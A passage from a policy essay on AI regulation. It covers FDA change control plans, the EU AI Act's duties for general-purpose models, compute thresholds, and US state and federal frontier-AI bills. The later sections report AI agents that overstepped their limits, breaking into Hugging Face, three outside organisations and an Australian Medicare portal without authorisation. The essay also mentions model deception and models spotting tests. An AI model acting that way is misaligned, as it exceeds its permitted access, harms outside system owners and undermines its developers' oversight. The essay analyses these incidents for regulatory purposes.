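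Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and attribute it to unidentified barriers. Makers with differing levels of experience had obtained plans, so inexperience doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. Timing probably explains part of the low uptake, because the FDA did not finalise its guidance until December 2024. Some makers may also retrain their models too rarely for a plan to be worth writing. Most AI devices reach the market by a route called 510(k), in which the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A maker who expects one update in three years may prefer to submit another 510(k).

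For now, the usual American practice is still to lock the model and require a new application to change it. The plan is promising, but there is little experience with using it.

### Generative AI and the two axes

A plan requires the maker to list changes and tests in advance, which is difficult for a device built on a large language model. On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on such devices, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper contains 26 questions but does not set policy, and the agency left open whether it would need new legal powers.

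Few such devices exist so far. In June the Congressional Research Service wrote that the FDA did not appear to have authorised any. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies with applications, mentions one that the agency cleared in December 2025. In that device, a language model handles the conversation while a fixed protocol makes the decisions, which may explain why the two sources disagree.

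The FDA proposes to judge risk along two axes. One is how independently the software acts, from giving neutral information, through directing the user towards an action and acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The other is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics gives some of the agency's examples:

| | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
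|---|---|---|
| Gives information or advice | Suggests hydrocortisone cream for a poison ivy rash | Advises whether to go to hospital with chest pain |
| Acts alone | Prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection | Orders clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

The agency would judge an output by what it does in practice, so adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction would not make it neutral information. A conversation can drift from harmless facts into telling the patient what to do, so testers would have to follow whole conversations. Sending everyone to hospital and sending too few people would both count as failures.

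The proposal departs openly from component-based regulation. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the agency as wanting to evaluate the final device as users will meet it, not the underlying model or any other isolated part. The FDA also accepts that the range of possible inputs may be too large for the usual testing. It suggests an approach based loosely on how doctors qualify, with standard tests of knowledge and safe behaviour followed by checks on real or simulated patients. This approach has the same weakness as a driving test for driverless cars. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) adds that the agency does not explain how makers should write the design requirements from which the pass marks would come, so the problem of the missing specification remains.

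### Less proof before sale, more checking after

The discussion paper's most important question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for more monitoring afterwards. A maker might periodically repeat the original tests, have independent clinicians review samples of real outputs, and watch for declining performance.

Innolitics strongly favours the exchange. It argues that a study before sale covers only one version and one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. It adds that companies would spend less before earning anything, which benefits its clients. The argument is sound but incomplete, because patients bear the risk in the meantime and the exchange protects them only if the monitoring takes place.

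The record of post-approval studies is discouraging. Rathi and colleagues (2015) followed high-risk treatment devices that the FDA had approved in 2010 and 2011, and found that only about 13 per cent of the studies begun after approval were complete three to five years later. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a study of 950 devices, of which 60 had been involved in 182 recalls. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The figures don't show whether AI devices do worse than others, but they are a reason not to weaken checks before approval until checks afterwards work. Lenz reports that the FDA has for years allowed, in principle, relaxing the former in exchange for the latter, but has been reluctant to do so in practice.

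Many generative devices will also run on another company's model, so the maker will not control every update. Innolitics advises makers to sign contracts that provide a fixed version and advance notice of changes, and has suggested rerunning a test every night to catch unannounced ones. Even if the test catches a change, patients may already have been using the new version for hours.

### More than 500 comments

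The FDA received more than 500 comments by the October deadline or soon after, according to *GenAI*, a report by RAPS, a society of regulatory specialists. Commenters disagree mainly about who should bear the burden and how firm the FDA's boundaries should be.

Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing healthcare providers want developers, not doctors, to be responsible for safety and performance. The groups argue that the companies are best placed to evaluate their own tools. This argument is persuasive for faults in the model but less persuasive for distribution shift, which a hospital may notice before the developer does because the hospital knows when its patients or scanners change.

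The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but asks for objective criteria and worked examples. The Chamber worries that similar devices on either side of a cutoff could face very different requirements, and that makers would design around the cutoff instead of the risk. It also objects to treating devices for patients as riskier by default. The FDA's reason is that patients often cannot check an output, which seems fair unless a clinician sees the output before anyone acts on it.

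Firms may wait a long time for detailed guidance. Covington notes that the FDA's 2019 paper on AI devices led to such guidance only years later, and that the agency made policy one device at a time in the meantime.

### Planned changes under the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act contains a similar idea in much less detail. A provider must have a high-risk system assessed again after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that keeps learning after sale is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation.

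*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed the description must be. A provider might write "periodic retraining to maintain performance" and claim that this covers almost any new version. The paper treats the American plan, with its named changes, fixed tests and pass marks, as the most developed model for filling the gap. Standards or guidance could require the same in Europe before the rules for products apply in August 2028.

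The FDA examines and authorises each plan, while under the AI Act a notified body checks it, or the maker does so alone where the law lets it follow harmonised standards instead. Europe's medical device law has no direct equivalent of such plans, so an update may count as planned under the AI Act but still need approval from the maker's notified body under the device rules.

### Rules that expect revision

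Authorities can also plan changes to the rules themselves, which is called adaptive regulation. A PCCP applies the same principle to a single product. In *Planned Adaptation in Risk Regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) found only a handful of US health, safety and environmental programmes that both produced new knowledge about a risk and routinely revised their rules in response.

Air quality is the classic example. US law requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its limits every five years, with advice from an independent scientific committee. For airborne particles, the agency completed reviews in 1987, 1997, 2006, 2012 and 2020, six to ten years apart. The 1997 review followed a lawsuit by the American Lung Association over a missed deadline. The reviews do happen, but late, and partly because outsiders can sue. They have also led to stricter limits, with the annual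 limit for fine particles falling from 15 micrograms per cubic metre in 1997 to 12 in 2012 and 9 in 2024.

A five-year cycle that takes eight years is too slow for AI. Under the AI Act, the European Commission is to consider every year whether to amend the list of high-risk uses, which is more realistic. But a yearly review can achieve little without evidence from use, and the high-risk rules have produced none because they do not yet apply to anyone. The 2026 amendments were therefore not adaptation in the sense of McCray and colleagues.

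Regulatory sandboxes are meant to supply evidence sooner. In a sandbox, a firm tries out a new product under an authority's supervision, usually for a limited time and with some rules relaxed or explained. The AI Act requires member states to set up sandboxes. Firms that follow the authority's guidance in good faith avoid fines under the Act but remain liable for harm. Britain's medicines regulator chose five technologies for the pilot of its medical AI sandbox, including a system for monitoring other AI tools in hospitals.

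Most evidence on sandboxes concerns money. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli et al., 2020) found that financial firms that entered Britain's first sandbox went on to raise about 15 per cent more capital. This shows that investors valued the supervision, but it does not show that customers were safer. Sandboxes are also too small to reveal rare failures. If 2,000 patients use a device without serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as one in 667, by the rule of three. A sandbox is more useful for finding out whether a monitoring method works or whether clinicians understand an update notice.

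### Objections to adaptation

Rules that may change create less uncertainty when the authority fixes the conditions for a change and the date of a review beforehand. A PCCP, for example, sets out for a maker in advance exactly which tests an update must pass. Businesses often complain that changeable rules make investment risky, which is a fair criticism of open-ended discussion papers and postponed deadlines but applies much less to a PCCP.

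A more serious worry is that each revision will make the rules a little laxer. Firms have most of the data and a strong interest in looser requirements, while the people who might be injured are scattered and usually unaware of the risk. This is not inevitable, since the particle limits became stricter over nearly thirty years, but the conditions there were unusual. Public money paid for much of the research, outsiders could enforce the reviews, and the law does not let the agency consider costs when it sets the limits. Authorities that regulate AI products have few of these protections.

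Data from use often accumulate too slowly to support quick decisions. Suppose a hospital uses a program to check 500 patients' scans a month for a disease that 1 per cent of them have, and the program's sensitivity falls from 90 to 80 per cent. The hospital sees only five ill patients a month and needs about 70 to have a good chance of detecting the decline, which takes 14 months. It must also find out which of the patients the program cleared were ill. Twenty such hospitals pooling their results could detect the same decline in about three weeks. Pooling would not help if the decline affected only one hospital, for example because that hospital had bought a new scanner.

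The Paragon Health Institute (2025), a US think tank, would limit special monitoring to devices that are both unpredictable and capable of serious harm, and leave the rest to the ordinary safety system. This makes sense when staff are scarce, though someone has to decide in advance which devices are predictable. Congress has asked the FDA to report on whether it needs new powers to oversee AI devices after they are sold.

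Some lawyers argue that a broadly worded rule needs no adaptation. A duty to take reasonable care applied to horse-drawn carts and now applies to driverless cars, because courts reinterpret "reasonable" as technology changes. PCCPs lend this view some support, since the FDA authorised the first ones under existing law, more than two years before Congress mentioned them.

Broad wording keeps the rule up to date but not the approval, which still covers one version of one product. Someone also has to decide what "reasonable" means for a retrained model. Courts usually do this after an injury. An authority can do it through guidance, as the experts on the UN vehicle rules are doing for "unreasonable risk", but then it is adapting its rules after all, and may have no timetable or duty to collect evidence.

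## Rules aimed at the developers of general-purpose models

A change control plan covers one device with a stated use, but a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, has no single use. The same model may draft letters in a law firm, answer questions on the control panel of a packing machine and write code for a bank. The developer may also use the model inside the company, where it can do harm before it is sold.

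Suppose a developer trains a model, a software firm builds an assistant on it, and a hospital uses the assistant to sort patients' letters by urgency. A rule could apply to any of four things.

| Unit of regulation | Example of a duty | What the rule can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Test the weights for help with making weapons | Tools and instructions that the software firm adds |
| The finished system | Test the assistant as the hospital will use it | Anything the model does before it is part of a product |
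| The use | Check every system that ranks patients by urgency | Uses that nobody thought to list |
| The developer | Publish a safety plan for all its work and follow it | Dangerous models from companies too small to be covered |

### How the AI Act gained a chapter on models

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, assumed that every system had an intended purpose and based the strictness of its rules on that purpose. Much of the final Act still works this way, and the Commission's official summary, *AI Act*, describes its rules as concerning "specific uses of AI". General-purpose models fitted badly into the draft. A developer could truthfully say that its model was not intended for hiring or medicine, while a small firm that built a hiring tool on the model would have had to answer for training it had not carried out.

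EU governments were already discussing the gap when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *Toward a Federal Framework*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, says the EU then "scrambled" to make the Act cover generative models. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy still wanted to regulate how models were used and leave the models themselves to codes of conduct. The compromise was a separate chapter with two levels of duty.

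The EU AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document it, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content and inform the companies that build on it. A second level of rules applies to models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that comes from the most capable models and could spread widely through the EU. The Act presumes such risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can also designate a model on other grounds.

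A common estimate is that training takes six calculations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text, that gives

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵.

This model is over the European line. It would be well under the line of 10²⁶ that California uses.

Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, including by attacking them, and assess and reduce the risks. They must report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists cybersecurity, harmful manipulation and loss of human control among the risks they must address.

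### The safety chapter of the Code of Practice

The Act does not say how to do any of this. A Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025, fills in the detail. It is voluntary, and a developer may comply in another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter a developer takes these steps:

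1. It writes a framework that says how it will assess risks and what level of risk it will accept.
2. For each model it examines at least four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation.
3. It tests the model, normally with independent outside evaluators as well as its own staff, and compares the results with the levels in its framework.
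4. It goes ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable, and sends the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, a report with its reasons.
5. It keeps watching the model and reports serious incidents. The first report is due within 2 days if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm.

This is management-based regulation with something close to a safety case for each model. It covers more than the weights, since the developer has to consider the tools a model may use and guard against the developer's own staff. But the developer decides how much risk is acceptable, and the AI Office has to judge whether that decision was reasonable.

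### What the EU enforces in late 2026

The duties have applied since August 2025, though models already on sale by then have until August 2027. The Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). In September a spokesperson said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

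So far the AI Office has mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It then turned to two incidents from the summer, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the Office found insufficient, according to *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026), which relays a Euronews report. In November the Commission asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been and what the companies had changed (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). No fine or recall had become public by early December.

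Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The companies' best argument is that an agent in a test environment is clearly being tested. But Article 55 requires developers to assess systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale and use. The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, though that phrase describes planned trials and fits an accidental escape poorly. The Commission's broader reading seems closer to the purpose of the chapter. If the exemption applies, the Act will do little to regulate the period in which a new model is least understood.

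Limited enforcement capacity is a more ordinary problem. The EU's model evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Uuk describes an open letter whose supporters, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, complain that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations and ask the EU to build the means to check those declarations.

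### Can a model be safe by itself?

Testing the model for safety makes sense only if safety is a property of the model. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that it usually isn't. A phishing email, for example, tricks someone into opening a harmful attachment, but its text may say only that a project is due and that the details are attached. The harm is in the attachment, which the model has no access to, so a model could refuse to help with phishing only by refusing to write emails. Similarly, most of what a bioterrorist would need to ask is ordinary biology.

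Narayanan and Kapoor want the main defences to sit outside the model, for instance in email scanners. They want testers to measure how much a new model adds to what attackers can already do, and to treat the results as an early warning. They make exceptions for a few outputs, such as sexual images of children, that are harmful however they are used.

Cullen O'Keefe's reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), accepts many of these points but not the general conclusion. Some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and deciding which takes judgement. One reason to correct the model is that the change reaches every product built on it, whereas thousands of customers would each have to add a filter. The correction may not last, however, because fine-tuning can produce emergent misalignment in a model that previously behaved well.

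The phishing argument is strong, but by the essay's own account it concerns misuse. When an agent breaks into a computer system that nobody told it to enter, there is no criminal user hiding the context. The argument still partly applies, because whether the agent gets out depends on its network access, its permissions and the people watching it, none of which is in the weights. But the developer controls all three, so defences further downstream come too late.

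### Rules that follow the use

If safety depends on context, a natural response is to regulate uses. Hospitals, banks and airlines already have regulators who know what can go wrong, and a rule about ranking patients applies whichever model is used. Koonin (2026), a physicist at the Hoover Institution, thinks regulating applications is broadly feasible and already under way. He considers it much harder to control the development of frontier models (the most capable at a given time), partly because governments cannot easily verify what developers elsewhere are doing.

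*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the most detailed criticism of rules on uses. A hospital using a model cannot find or repair a tendency to deceive that arose in training, and may itself be harmed by it. Rules on uses can also burden far more people than rules on developers. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affected access to jobs, loans or health care. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that a firm advertising a vacancy on social media might have needed both documents, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

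That shows how badly a definition can go wrong more than it shows that use-based rules must fail. The US medicines regulator's plan to judge a generative device in the form patients will encounter is also a use-based rule, and a fairly narrow one. The objection about training is harder to answer, because no rule about hospitals can apply to a model that has not left the laboratory.

### Counting calculations

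A threshold such as 10²⁵ calculations is practical because a developer can estimate the figure before training starts. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) defends it as a filter that selects models for closer scrutiny, which does not require proof that a model is dangerous. Caputo (2025) explains that the filter used to work well because more computing power in the first, longest phase of training led to roughly predictable gains in ability, and few companies could afford that much computing power.

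Caputo also thinks this period is ending. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, improved largely by spending more computing time on each answer, which a count of training calculations doesn't include. The smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it was almost certainly below California's proposed threshold. A hundred small models working together could be as capable as one large model and still not meet the threshold.

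The count of training calculations is also uncertain. Someone has to decide whether to include calculations lost when a training run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, and whether to include computing power used to generate artificial training data. These choices determine whether some models exceed the threshold, and companies have a reason to prefer the choices that keep their models below it.

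A law could instead refer directly to dangerous abilities. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants the US government's AI standards centre to develop a definition based on capabilities and keep it current. Such a definition would be closer to the real concern. But, as Ball and Ramakrishnan warn, developers have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brings them under the law.

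### Regulating the company

They themselves propose regulating the company. A law might cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research into general AI models, a figure they offer only as an illustration. They compare this to banking regulation. A regulator can approve a drug as a product because what its maker does after it leaves the factory rarely makes it more dangerous, but bad management can ruin a bank's sound product overnight, so regulators supervise the bank itself.

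If a company reports at regular intervals on everything it is training, storing or using, nobody has to decide when an altered model becomes a new one. Rules that apply to the company can also cover things that are not models, such as a stolen training method or an employee who sabotages a safety system. They can cover combinations of models too. A company might have one model that acts skilfully on its own and another, weaker one that knows a great deal about dangerous viruses. Each may be tolerable alone, but the pair is more worrying, and testing the models separately could miss the added risk, just as separate tests of a camera and a radar can miss a joint failure.

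One objection is that a developer could split its spending among several subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators have long treated companies under common control as one, and that evasion would be easy to spot among so few firms. Their answer to a second objection, about falling costs, is weaker. If the cost of building a model with a given ability falls tenfold a year, a model that costs $1 billion today would cost $10 million in two years, and companies far below the threshold could build it. They concede that they have no very good answer to the risks from such models, beyond making society more resilient.

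Choosing which company to regulate also leaves open what that company must do. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, objects to borrowing from product law, and a good reason to agree is that a model can cause harm before it is sold. But bank supervision works only because supervisors have capital requirements and accounts to check, and AI developers have nothing as well tested for supervisors to use. For now, it seems sensible to place each duty with whoever can carry it out. In the hospital example, the software firm can test the assistant on real letters, and only the developer can keep an unfinished model from reaching the internet.

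### California and New York

California's SB 53 combines two of the triggers. Since January 2026 it has applied to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, with heavier duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of one incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. They must also report to the state's emergency office on risks from models they use internally. Any covered developer must publish a report on a new frontier model before releasing it. The law also protects employees who raise concerns, and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation.

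Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The term covers only loss of control that causes injury or death, harm from a catastrophic risk, injury resulting from theft of or tampering with model weights, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Late amendments brought it close to California's law, but the act shortens the reporting period to 72 hours and sets up an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

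CSIS sees these laws as part of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks. Their weakness is that a company can comply by publishing a poor framework and following it. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the US advocacy group ARI, objected in summer 2026 that no law or proposal then required a developer's safety practices to be adequate. It added that each of the three leading developers had retreated from or worked around its own commitments in the previous two years.

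### Three bills in Congress

The federal proposals of late 2026 go further. The earliest, the FRONTIER Act, grew out of a 269-page draft whose main duties applied to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. *Congress moves at tech pace* records that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the core of that draft as a bill on 23 July. Trahan has since revised the bill, so far without Obernolte's formal support. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act are newer. The discussion draft comes from Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy, who had released an outline on 19 November. The comparison below follows *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

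| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Before release | No binding federal safety standards | The government must approve each advanced model | Models must meet government standards |
| Power to block a dangerous model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
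| Tests before internal use | None reported | None reported | Yes |
| New liability for unintended actions | None reported | None reported | Yes, towards third parties |

All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

Supporters of independent evaluators argue that fixed rules cannot keep up with the technology. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes the idea, wants a competitive market of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes" (statement in Capitol Releases). His proposal is similar to Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets and is open to the same objections, that verifiers can be captured and that some disasters produce no outcomes to measure until it is too late.

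Evaluators inside the company could examine a model before the developer's own staff started using it, and they would have the internal access that outside auditors usually lack. The US nuclear regulator keeps resident inspectors at power plants for similar reasons. But it has decades of experience with a few types of reactor, while AI evaluators would have to invent many of their tests and might come to depend on the company's engineers for explanations.

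Approval before release, the central requirement of the MONITOR Act, is the closest of the three approaches to traditional product licensing. It puts the burden on the developer, who cannot sell a model until it is approved. It also has the same limits as testing, since a language model may be able to distinguish a test from real use. And it does not cover a model that the developer is still using privately.

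Only the SAFE draft deals directly with the pace of development. It would let the government's AI standards centre require limits on how fast capabilities grow and set levels of human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three, but note that most of its measures would start only after 18 months. Emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost at once.

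### An agent in a Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of it only in September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

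The EU's duties already applied to OpenAI in June, though nobody could yet enforce them. If the breach was serious enough, the Code would have given OpenAI five days to report it to Brussels, starting when the company learned that its model was involved. OpenAI could have argued that a breach in Australia posed no systemic risk to the EU, or that the testing exemption applied. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, quotes a similar complaint from the European lawmaker Brando Benifei, who said that the EU learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post.

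SB 53 was also in force, but it probably required no report. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and a minor breach falls far short of what the law defines as a catastrophe. The incident would have counted only if the agent had also deceived OpenAI in a way that pointed to a much larger danger. New York's 72-hour deadline would have been short enough, but that law had not taken effect, and it defines an incident similarly.

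Among the federal proposals, the SAFE draft would probably have made the most difference. Its evaluators could have tested the agent before OpenAI used it, even internally, and its liability rule is aimed at unintended actions against outsiders. The final wording would determine whether an Australian agency could sue under it. Approval under the MONITOR Act would have helped only if the model had been up for release and the tests had revealed the behaviour. Under the FRONTIER Act, an independent evaluator might have found weak controls on agents.

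Liability would have had little effect in this case, because the harm was minor and any damages would have been small. The breach mattered mostly as a warning. Australia's privacy law requires organisations that hold data to report serious breaches, but they cannot report a break-in they don't know about. A rule requiring developers to tell a system's owner when their agent has entered it without permission would have suited the case better than most of these rules. It would need no computing or revenue threshold and no proof of injury, but it would still depend on the developer noticing what its agents had done.
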